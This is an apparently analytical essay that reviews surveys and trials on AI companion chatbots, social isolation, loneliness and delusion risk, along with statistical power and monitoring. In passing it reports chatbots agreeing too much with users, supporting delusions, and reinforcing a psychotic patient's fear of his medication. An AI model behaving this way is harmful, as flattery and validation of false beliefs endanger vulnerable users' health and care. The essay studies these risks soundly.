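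The two results probably use different units. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.107, so testing 0.07 against the upper bound of 0.10 gives (0.07 − 0.10) / 0.107, or about −0.3, but the reported test statistic is −3.15. The difference would be explained if the researchers standardised every variable for the equivalence test, including the yes-or-no measure of companionship. That measure has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the well-being score has one of about 1.3, judging by the item statistics in the journal supplement. Multiplying by 0.32 and dividing by 1.3 converts the interaction to 0.017 and its standard error to 0.026, which gives a test statistic of about −3.2, almost exactly the reported value.

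The paper does not state the scaling, so this is an inference. If it is right, the bound of 0.10 equals about 0.41 points in the original units, and the whole interval fits inside it. But the test then treats effects nearly as large as the entire well-being gap between companion users and others as "too small to matter", so passing it rules out only a very strong interaction.

The journal version also gives a Bayes factor of 6.55 in favour of no interaction, meaning that the data are 6.55 times as probable if there is no interaction as they are under an alternative that allows for a range of sizes. A reader who began with even odds would end up about 87% sure that there is none. But the result depends heavily on the alternative. If the alternative allows for very large interactions, an estimate of 0.07 fits it poorly, so the Bayes factor strongly favours no interaction. A rough calculation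 with an alternative in which interactions are typically around 0.1 points gives a factor of only about 1.2, which is hardly any evidence for no interaction.

The preprint's results for the other two measures of companionship are more helpful. The interaction is 0.01 for the measure based on participants' descriptions of their chatbots and −0.02 for the one based on donated chats. The 0.01 estimate should be more precise than the headline estimate, because about half the sample counts as companion users instead of an eighth. But the definition is also looser, and groups someone who calls a chatbot "friend and tool" with someone who calls it a boyfriend.

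### Heavy use and the number of confidants

The study found a clearer interaction between network size and intensity of use. The seven items on the intensity scale include time spent per day, the number of chatbots a person can confide in, and attitudes such as being proud to use chatbots or sorry if they disappeared. In the preprint's model of well-being, the coefficient is 0.24 for intensity, 0.51 for network size and −0.11 for their product (p < 0.001). Network size must be in standard deviations, because with raw scores the model would predict well-being above 7, the top of the scale, for the average user.

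The slope of well-being on intensity is therefore 0.24 − 0.11 × network size. It is 0.35 for people whose networks are one standard deviation below average (about one relative and one friend to confide in) and 0.13 for people whose networks are one standard deviation above (three or four of each). It reaches zero only for people with unusually large networks (five to eight of each). The table shows predicted well-being relative to someone with average intensity and an average network. Light and heavy users are one unit below and above average intensity.

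| Confidants | Light users | Heavy users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | −0.86 | −0.16 | 0.70 |
| Many | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Heavy use is associated with higher well-being in both groups, and the association is stronger among people with few confidants. If heavy use caused the higher well-being, this would support social compensation, because isolated people would benefit more.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same coefficient differently. A larger network is associated with a smaller gain for heavy users (0.40 points per standard deviation) than for light users (0.62), and they worry that intensive chatbot use undermines the benefits of friendship. They connect this to the displacement hypothesis, which they call "social substitution." The product term is consistent with both readings, because network size changes the slope for intensity by the same amount as intensity changes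 the slope for network size. But the substitution reading fits the table less well, because heavy users with many confidants score higher than light users with many confidants. If chatbots were eroding the value of people's friendships, the heavy users should score lower, unless heavy use had some other benefit that outweighed the loss.

The compensation interpretation is also uncertain. Some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, and they would score higher on both "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" and "I am satisfied with my life". Contented people may also be prouder of their hobbies. Among the participants who donated chats, the association between intensity and well-being was slightly negative (−0.08) and not significant. People with many confidants already score well on items such as support and belonging, so they have less room to score higher.

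The association between intensity of use and well-being also depended on the purpose of use. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, well-being barely varied with intensity (a slope of about −0.01), while among other users, more intense use was associated with higher well-being (a slope of 0.29). Zhang and colleagues describe the 0.30 difference between these slopes as lower well-being with more intense companionship use, but the gap between the groups widens because heavy users with other motives report higher well-being.

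Companion users who were more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being (a slope of −0.31, compared with 0.07 among other users), perhaps because people with serious problems have more to confide. When the researchers analysed the chats, they found emotional distress in 61% of the conversations with highly personal disclosures and suicidal thoughts in 18%. Neither interaction was significant when they identified companion users from their descriptions instead.

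### How the news reported it

News coverage has mostly presented the study as evidence that isolated users fare worse. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), from the university's own AI institute, Stanford HAI, reports that intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor well-being. *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the harm as greatest among "vulnerable users with limited offline social networks".

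The interaction of −0.11 implies the opposite of the first statement. Among people with small networks, more intense use went with higher well-being. The second statement would also require an interaction to support it, and the only one in the right direction, 0.07, could easily be due to chance.

The preprint's wording probably added to the confusion. Its abstract says companionship use is linked to lower well-being particularly when people lack strong human support, but its results section describes the relevant statistical interaction as negligible.

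PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) says that people with small networks who used chatbots to make virtual friends had poor well-being. The data support this on average, but people with small networks who used chatbots for other reasons also had lower well-being than people with large networks, and the lowest scores in the table belong to light users with few confidants. This is the main effect of having few confidants (b2), and it would appear even if chatbots affected everyone equally.

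### Lonelier participants in the trials

Randomised trials can provide better tests. Researchers can randomly assign a chatbot and compare its causal effect among isolated and connected participants, although they cannot randomise isolation itself.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the trial best suited to this question, which took place in France. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Half of the adults in it were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days. Unlike the smaller trials, it found harm on average. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

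*Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) lists loneliness at the start of the trial, relationship status, gender, age and frequency of remote work as moderators. Naming them in advance prevents the researchers from trying dozens of subgroups and reporting the most striking. They planned to split participants at the pilot study's median loneliness score, 5 on a scale from 3 to 9, and test whether the chatbot's effect differed between the two groups. They also planned to record how often people ate alone and met friends before the trial, but did not list either as a moderator, which leaves relationship status as the closest to a measure of objective isolation.

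The abstract of the results describes the effects as "consistently adverse across outcome categories". These categories are kinds of outcome, such as loneliness and life satisfaction, so the description does not show that lonely participants fared as badly as others, or worse. Even planned subgroup tests can mislead when there are many of them. Testing five moderators on five main outcomes takes 25 tests, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no moderator mattered.

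Dinners eaten alone could even increase more among connected people, because someone who already eats alone seven nights a week cannot do so more often. Fréget suggests in Osmonbekov's article that a conversation with a chatbot might prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined to go out or have dinner with someone. That would reduce contact only for people who have someone to eat with. A trial could therefore find that chatbots isolate connected people more, while isolated people suffer more from losing the little contact they have.

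In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the lonelier people were, the more a caring chatbot relieved their loneliness, according to a university's summary of a seminar on the work. It is unclear from the summary whether the researchers had planned this comparison. The result would fit compensation, but some of the people who scored high on loneliness before the conversation were probably having a bad moment and would have returned to their usual level anyway. A fair test would check whether lonely people improved more with the chatbot than equally lonely people did in a control group.

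Lonely people also have more room to improve. Someone who starts at 5 out of 100 for loneliness cannot drop by 10 points. So even if lonelier people improve by more points, that is weak evidence that the chatbot works differently for them.

In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week Replika trial, people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The word-game group showed no such pattern. The trial was preregistered, but this result comes from a mediation analysis based on participants' own impressions of the chatbot's effects. It does not show that people who wanted connection became more or less lonely than others.

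Some evidence comes only from lonely people. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes an experiment that randomly divided 120 severely lonely students into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, which included sharing feelings, completing psychological assessments and getting help with academic work. These students became less lonely. In the interaction model, such a trial estimates b1 + b3, the effect among lonely people. It cannot separate b3 from b1 without a matching estimate for students who were not lonely. The structured plan may have helped as much as the chatbot did.

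The two-week trial that compared a chatbot with a fellow student has the reverse limitation, because it studied university students. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, told UBC that such students have many opportunities to meet people and that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people. Her hypothesis is reasonable, but the trial cannot test it.

### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

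A difference in effect between isolated and non-isolated users is much harder to detect than an average effect. Suppose a trial assigns half of its N participants to a chatbot, half of the people in each group are isolated, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The estimated average effect is the difference in mean outcome between two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error is 2/√N.

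The researchers estimate the interaction by calculating the effect separately for isolated and connected participants and subtracting one from the other. Each effect uses half the sample, so its standard error rises to 2/√(N/2), or about 2.8/√N. Subtracting the two effects combines their errors, so the interaction has a standard error of 4/√N, twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the average effect. If the interaction is half as large, they need 16 times as many.

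A trial needs about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations. If the effect is 0.125 among isolated people and 0.075 among connected people, the same chance of detecting the 0.05 difference between them requires about 50,000 people, assuming the two groups are equal in size. If only one participant in ten is isolated, the required sample nearly triples.

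Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people to complete their trial, enough to detect an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a comparison of the lonelier and less lonely halves could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.12 standard deviations. The effect could therefore be noticeably worse among lonelier people without the trial detecting it, although its sensitivity is good by the standards of chatbot research.

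Few of the Character.AI survey's 1,131 participants named companionship as their main use, which reduced its power to detect an interaction. With a standard error of 0.107, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.30 points, which is larger than the 0.22-point well-being gap in the same model. An interaction half as large as that gap would have had less than a one in five chance of reaching statistical significance, and detecting it reliably would have required about 8,400 similar participants.

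Measurement error shrinks the estimated interaction further. If the measures of chatbot use and isolation each have a reliability of 0.8, and the two are unrelated, the reliability of their product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the estimate shrinks by about a third. Measures based on two questions about confidants and one about the main reason for using chatbots may well have reliabilities below 0.8.

A survey of current users also misses people who have stopped. Suppose 100 isolated people start using a companion chatbot, and it makes 50 feel one point better and 50 feel one point worse, for an average effect of zero. If 30 of those who feel worse stop using it, the remaining 70 will be 0.43 points better off on average. If connected people who feel worse are less likely to quit, perhaps because they use the chatbot mostly for fun, the survey will make chatbots look better for isolated people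 than for connected ones. The survey would also miss people who became too unwell to fill it in.

The Character.AI survey also includes only users. It compares people who use the product for companionship with people who use it for entertainment, for information or out of curiosity. If role-play with chatbots harmed isolated people regardless of why they did it, this comparison would not detect the harm.

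Finally, the survey measured everything at once, and reverse causation may itself depend on isolation. A woman with close friends who has a bad week can phone one of them, while a woman with none may open Character.AI. Companionship use would then be more strongly associated with low well-being among isolated people even if it did nothing to them. If chatbots also comforted isolated people more, the two patterns could cancel out and leave an interaction near zero. There is some support for the first part of this story, since feeling less socially connected predicted later increases in chatbot use in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*

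Heavy use may also shrink a person's network before the survey. One participant wrote that the chatbots "made me to stop making friends", and another no longer talked to her husband. If these two participants had many confidants a year earlier, the survey would have grouped them with people who had always had few, and any harm particular to connected users would be counted as harm to isolated ones.

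### Delusions

None of these studies measured delusions or psychotic experiences as an outcome, so none tests whether isolation changes how chatbots affect these symptoms. The results for loneliness and well-being can't answer that question either, because isolation could increase one kind of harm from chatbots and reduce the other.

Two comments in the open-ended answers to the Character.AI survey describe difficulty telling what was real. One user described a past attachment that grew to a "borderline delusional level", in which the characters seemed more real and sentient than they were meant to be. Another reported often having "trouble separating reality from virtual world". This second user was married and had a family, so would probably not count as isolated by household or marital status. Two comments cannot show whether such experiences are more common among isolated users, and neither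 amounts to a diagnosis.

Testing whether chatbot use affects isolated people differently would require a very large trial. Suppose 5% of non-users and 7% of users report psychotic experiences over a year. A trial would need about 4,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If use added 2.5 percentage points among isolated people and 1.5 among connected people, detecting the difference between those increases would take around 70,000 people, half of them isolated. For diagnosed first episodes of psychosis, a trial would need about 220,000 people to detect a doubling of the average risk, and roughly 3.5 million for the equivalent comparison between isolated and connected users.

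## Which groups combine high vulnerability with heavy use

Trials large enough to compare isolated and connected users may be years away. Until then, researchers can ask the simpler questions of how high a group's background risk is and how much its members use chatbots for company. High-risk groups that rarely talk to chatbots will produce few chatbot-related cases, as will groups of heavy users who rarely become ill.

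Young adults with early psychotic symptoms are the greatest concern for both vulnerability and heavy use. Isolated older adults are the lowest concern for delusions, partly because few older people use chatbots for company. The groups in the middle of the table are hard to rank because the most useful surveys do not report their companionship use separately.

| Group | Background risk | Companionship use |
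|---|---|---|
| Young adults with early symptoms | High for psychosis | High |
| Migrants and minority members with few local ties | High for psychosis in some groups | Not reported for migrants |
| People who live alone or are bereaved | Probably raised for loneliness, less certain for psychosis | Not reported |
| Isolated older adults | Probably raised for loneliness, low for a first episode of schizophrenia | Low among older adults in general |

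### Companionship use by age

Estimates of companionship use depend heavily on the definition. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults directly about using chatbots "for companionship" (*How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026). In May, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed American internet users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which is unrelated to the Character.AI study of the same name. The center counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes as a companion user, and those purposes included entertainment as well as companionship when lonely and romantic chat. The table shows percentages of each age group.

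| Measure | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot use (Pew Research Center) | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center) | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Companionship (Pew Research Center) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Any of seven purposes (Elon University) | 36 | 38 | 17 | 14 |

The Elon and Pew results differ less than they appear to. Only a fifth of the 27% of internet users who met Elon's definition had turned to AI when they felt lonely. That is about 5% of all internet users, similar to Pew's figures for companionship.

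Older adults use chatbots less for every purpose, and those who do use them are also less likely to use them for companionship. About 11% of chatbot users under 30 do so, compared with roughly 4% of users over 65, although rounding makes the second figure imprecise.

Surveys of young people give higher figures. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. These users were lonelier than other respondents, but Gallup could not determine whether loneliness led to the use or followed from it. In an earlier American survey, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The surveys differ too much in countries, ages and questions to show a trend.

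Most of the young people in Gallup's survey were not isolated, since about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. A third (33%) used AI as a companion. Even if that third included all of the 7% without such a friendship, the other 26%, or nearly four in five young companion users, had one.

In a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). These figures cover any use, so they count a child who asked about dinosaurs the same as one who talks to a character every night.

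Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 45% among children who were lonely often or sometimes and 31% among those who were hardly ever or never lonely. It was 48% among children who found it hard to make friends and 31% among those who did not find it hard at all.

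Lonely children are therefore more exposed, but a rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that about 45% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI were hardly ever or never lonely.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Students who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, though the study could not show which came first. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

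### Young adults with early symptoms

Schizophrenia and related disorders usually follow a prodrome in the late teens to mid-twenties, the ages at which people use chatbots most. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analysed 952 responses. Participants completed the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, which lists 21 unusual experiences and asks how distressing each one is. The researchers classed the 267 people who scored 20 or more for distress, 28% of those analysed, as at elevated risk.

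People at elevated risk were about as likely to have tried generative AI as people at low risk (90% compared with 88%). But among those who had tried it, the elevated-risk group used it more intensively and in more personal ways.

| Among people who had used AI | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83) |
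| Had used it on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 (1.25 to 2.32) |
| Started six or more conversations on a typical day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25) |
| Spent over 30 minutes on a typical session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08) |
| Saw AI as a companion | 33.4% | 46.9% | 1.76 (1.30 to 2.39) |
| Saw AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 (1.85 to 3.43) |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 (2.24 to 4.24) |
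| Saw AI as a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% | 2.62 (1.29 to 5.32) |

The abstract lists time spent among the differences between the groups, but the results show no clear difference in session length. People at elevated risk did start more conversations. The odds ratios also make differences look larger than the percentages do when an answer is common. For example, people at elevated risk had about three times the odds of seeing AI as a therapist but were only about twice as likely to see it as one.

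Buck and Maheux also asked participants whether they agreed with 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Between 13% and 31% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each one, compared with 3% to 15% of the low-risk group. Some statements are much closer to a delusion than others. The elevated-risk group agreed most often (31%) that AI systems are at heart an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which many people could hold as a political opinion. Two other results are more worrying. In the elevated-risk group, 24% agreed that AI helped them understand secret messages meant only for them, compared with 7% of the low-risk group, and 17% agreed that it gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3%.

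Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The screening questionnaire and the AI statements both cover unusual beliefs, so someone who already thinks strangers are watching her will tend to score high on both, even if AI has had no effect on her. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap.

The screen identifies people who are more likely than others to meet the criteria for high risk if a clinician assesses them. It does not diagnose psychosis, and a high score alone does not show that someone meets those criteria. A person can reach 20 through a few very distressing experiences or many less distressing ones.

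A high score also does not mean that someone will probably become ill. Even at five times the incidence that Jongsma and colleagues found, only about one of the 952 participants would have a first episode in the following year, although at least 267 of them had high scores.

Because participants answered only once, the survey cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its members may use more online tools than other young adults. The researchers also did not report how much social contact participants had. They found a difference in exposure, but it remains unknown whether an hour of use is riskier for people with early symptoms, or for the isolated people among them.

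Still, there is no comparable evidence of both high risk and heavy personal use for any other group. The distress score correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than with using it for learning (0.14) or automating tasks (0.15), so people with more symptoms turn to AI especially for support.

Autistic young people may be another group at risk, although the evidence is very limited. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a series of three autistic patients, aged 14, 17 and 30, who used chatbots intensively and withdrew from family and peers. One had mania with psychotic features and another died by suicide. Three cases are too few to estimate how common such outcomes are. The review is also not always reliable, as its main table lists psychotic symptoms for a survey of Chinese students whose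 reported results concern depression.

### Migrants and minority members with few local ties

Several migrant and minority groups have a much higher incidence of psychosis than the majority, so the same relative increase in risk would cause more extra cases among them. How much they use chatbots for company is less clear.

In the United States, 31% of Black and 29% of Hispanic internet users were companion users by Elon University's broad definition, compared with 24% of white users. The differences are modest, and age or use for entertainment may explain some of them. They are also weak evidence about migrants, because most Black Americans were born in the United States and many white Americans were born abroad.

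Given the ethnic density effect, even a survey that recorded country of birth would also need to ask about local ties. A national survey that recorded only country of birth would group a Ghanaian nurse in a small German town, who may have nobody nearby who shares her first language, with her sister in Hamburg, who sees Ghanaian friends every week.

A nurse who has recently moved to a German-speaking country might find a chatbot especially useful for practising German, understanding a letter from the tax office and having company after a night shift. It would be much less useful if she began to suspect her colleagues of plotting against her. A survey of newcomers should therefore ask separately about practical help, company and advice on whom to trust, since heavy use for translation would not suggest much risk.

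### People who live alone or are bereaved

The genetic evidence suggests that living alone is more often a consequence of psychosis than a cause of it. Bereavement can leave someone without a confidant even in a large family.

None of the surveys above reports companionship use by living arrangement or bereavement. Other evidence about loss is mixed. Some of the people Yuan and colleagues interviewed had turned to a companion chatbot after a loss, but breakups did not lead to more chatbot use in Folk and Dunn's panel.

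Bereavement may create a particular risk because it gives people a strong reason to want something impossible to be true. A chatbot's tendency to agree may do little harm to a lonely person who only wants to chat, but it could support a delusion in someone who hopes to reach a dead relative, like the woman who asked GPT-4o to help her find her brother.

A survey question about deaths in the past year would not have identified her as bereaved, because her brother had died three years earlier. Researchers should therefore ask about any important loss, when it happened, and whether the person uses a chatbot to talk about the dead or to imitate them.

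### Isolated older adults

Isolation is common among older adults, but few of them use chatbots for company. Pew Research Center reports a figure of 1% for Americans over 65. It does not separate isolated people from others, but the overall figure still limits how common such use can be among isolated people. If a third of older Americans are isolated, the top of the WHO's range, and all those who use chatbots for company are among them, only about 3% of isolated older adults use chatbots this way, or up to 4.5% if the 1% is rounded down from almost 1.5%. The limit is higher if fewer older people are isolated.

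Older adults are less likely than younger people to have a first episode of schizophrenia, so on current evidence they probably account for few chatbot-associated delusions. Loneliness is the larger concern for them, and a chatbot might help with it. But most trials of chatbot companionship recruited students or adults online, so they are a poor guide to how it affects an 80-year-old who seldom leaves home.

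This ranking could change. The share of Americans over 65 who had used a chatbot rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, although Pew changed its question slightly between the surveys. Use could also spread quickly if care homes or relatives introduced chatbots to people who would not have sought them out. People with poor memory might find it especially hard to notice when a chatbot contradicts itself or makes something up.

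### The prevention paradox

A group can have the highest risk per person and still account for a minority of cases. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this problem, known as the prevention paradox, in the 1980s. Suppose that 10% of a million people are isolated, and that psychosis develops each year in 50 per 100,000 of them and in 25 per 100,000 of everyone else. Isolated people would then account for 50 of the 275 new cases each year.

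| Invented example | People | Cases per 100,000 | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 100,000 | 50 | 50 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 25 | 225 | 82% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 27.5 | 275 | 100% |

These figures include all cases of psychosis, whether or not chatbots contributed. If chatbots caused a fifth of the cases in each group, that would be 10 cases among isolated people and 45 among everyone else. A safeguard aimed only at isolated people could then prevent at most 10 cases. A safeguard that applied to everyone would prevent as many if it stopped about 18% of the 55 cases.

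Targeting the safeguard at isolated people is still more efficient per person, because it could prevent 10 cases per 100,000 of them, compared with 5 per 100,000 among everyone else. This matters if the safeguard is expensive, such as regular phone calls from a nurse, but much less if it is a change to the model itself, which costs about the same whether it applies to one user in ten or to all of them.

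Isolated people would account for a larger share of the cases that chatbots caused if they also used chatbots more and were more susceptible. Suppose they were twice as likely as connected people to be heavy users, and heavy use raised their risk by twice as large a percentage. Together with their doubled background risk, they would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely as connected people to develop psychosis because of a chatbot. Even then, they would account for 47% of these cases, slightly less than half.

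The same pattern appears in Buck and Maheux's survey. Of the 315 participants who saw AI as a companion, 202 were in the low-risk group, because that group was much larger. But the pattern does not hold for every outcome. Of the 60 people who agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, 41 were at elevated risk, so targeting people at elevated risk makes more sense for this problem.

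Targeting also depends on identifying isolated users. Suppose a company uses software that infers isolation from conversations, and it flags 80% of isolated users but also 20% of the others. Among a million users, 100,000 of them isolated, it would flag 80,000 isolated people and 180,000 others, so 69% of the flags would be wrong. It would also miss 20,000 isolated people. The company would have to analyse private conversations for signs of loneliness, which might discourage people from mentioning it.

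Safeguards in the model should apply to everyone. A chatbot that questions implausible accusations, admits what it cannot know and does not claim to be conscious would help isolated users without having to identify them. Costly or intrusive help, such as clinical assessment, is better targeted at particular users, based on signs of illness as well as isolation. For example, a sociable student who has stopped sleeping and believes a chatbot has chosen him for a mission needs help more urgently than a contented man who lives alone.

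General safeguards also have drawbacks. A warning that appears in millions of ordinary conversations will annoy people and may lead them to ignore it. A model that ends a conversation at the first mention of loneliness would do the most harm to people who have nobody else to talk to.

### Chatbots for people who have no one else

The case for allowing isolated people to use chatbots for company depends on what company they would otherwise have, which may not include a close friend. One respondent to Elon University's survey lived "a very isolated life" because of health conditions and relied on AI for social contact. Another, who had no friends, enjoyed having "someone" to talk to when bored. For people like them, the realistic alternative may be talking to no one, and in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a conversation with a chatbot reduced loneliness much more than doing nothing did.

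Some people also find it easier to be honest with a chatbot. In the European survey that Reuters reported, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists. More respondents, 68%, found it easy to discuss these issues with friends, but people without friends don't have that option.

Fairness is another reason for companies and governments not to restrict chatbot use by isolated people in particular. An adult with a large family who loses access to a chatbot can phone a sister, but isolated people have fewer alternatives and would lose more. There is also no good evidence that the same use harms isolated people more than others.

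People with nobody else to talk to also have nobody to notice when a chatbot is wrong. In Elon University's survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality. These are users' impressions, not diagnoses, but an isolated person who feels this way may have to ask the same chatbot about it because they have no friend to ask.

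Palaniyappan and Krishnadas described a 19-year-old patient who, according to Abesadze and colleagues, called his chatbot Noah, confided mainly in it and believed that only it understood him. Its replies supported his fear of medication, and he did not take his antipsychotics as prescribed. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness, worked with him on safer chatbot use and helped restore his human support. The case shows that a comforting chatbot can keep someone from treatment, but it cannot show how much the change in chatbot use contributed to his improvement, because his doctors did all of this together.

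Privacy can also be dangerous when someone needs to intervene in an emergency. Another respondent to the Elon University survey valued AI as a place to express suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Freedom from judgment may help people talk about such feelings. The relief of talking to a chatbot may also remove some of the discomfort that leads people to look for company, although people who cannot leave home have fewer chances to find it.

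These objections are a stronger reason to change how chatbots respond than to deny isolated adults access. A company can make its chatbot less likely to agree with delusions, better at encouraging human contact and able to connect a suicidal user with someone who can help, while adults keep a source of comfort. Any restriction should be gradual. Replika's removal of a feature distressed many of its users, and 24% of the companion users in Elon University's survey said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot".

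In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. The survey also found that adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, yet 49% of them expected harm. These answers are mostly judgements about other people and do not show what happens to someone with no alternative.

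Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) holds that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18. With an age limit, a company does not have to work out which children are lonely, and adults already accept limits on children's choices that they would reject for themselves. Children also usually have parents and teachers who can help, although those without a trusted adult may most want a chatbot's company.

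The survey evidence is too weak to show that using chatbots for companionship harms the average child, and lonely children would lose more from a ban than other children would. Age limits are also poorly enforced, since the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. Limiting romantic role-play and chatbots' claims to have human feelings would be easier to defend than banning all personal conversation, because a 15-year-old with no one else to ask could still find out where to get help.

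## What population monitoring could detect

Chatbot companies, hospitals and national registers already hold data that could help show whether chatbots are making delusions more common. These data could reveal a large rise in psychosis, or a sudden change after a company releases a new model. They are much less useful for testing whether social isolation moderates the harm, because hardly any of them include how much contact people had with others before they started using chatbots.

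| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | Users whose messages suggest illness or strong attachment | Non-users and life outside the chat | Only what users mention |
| Health records | Patients whose notes mention a chatbot | Use that patients or clinicians do not bring up | Absent from the published results |
| Harm reports | People who choose to report harm | Everyone else | Mostly as a result of use |
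| Registers | New diagnoses in a whole population | Chatbot use | Living alone, at best |

### Estimates from chatbot companies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures. It estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so Au Yeung and colleagues put the number of people at roughly 560,000. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a group that overlaps with the first.

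Later figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new estimate of how many show signs of psychosis or mania. Applying the old rate to the new total gives 630,000 people, but this assumes the rate has not changed, which is what monitoring should check.

The 560,000 figure counts people whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to their illness. Many people with these conditions use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else, and some would show signs of illness in whatever they wrote. If 1% of users had an illness that can cause these symptoms, and 7% of them wrote something in a given week that revealed it, that would account for the whole 0.07% even if ChatGPT had no effect. To estimate how many additional cases chatbots cause,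 researchers need to know how many of the same people would have become ill without them, and a company has no data on people who do not use its product.

The estimate also covers only one week. The total for a year could range from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if different people did so each week. Neither total is comparable with the 21.4 first episodes per 100,000 people a year that Jongsma and colleagues found, because OpenAI's estimate includes people who have been ill for decades.

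### False alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. The table shows an invented example in which 0.05% of a million users have signs of psychosis or mania, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.9%.

| Invented example | With signs | Without signs | Total |
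|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged users | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |

The classifier flags 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share, and only 31% of those flags are correct. The wrongly flagged users might include a novelist drafting a scene, or a woman who describes her brother's delusions and asks how to help him.

False alarms also make trends hard to interpret. If the true number of cases doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 31%, to about 1,900. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, flags would rise by 69%, to about 2,450, with no change in anybody's health. A small update to the classifier could therefore look like a rise in cases or hide a real one.

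Researchers can correct for these errors if they know how large they are:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

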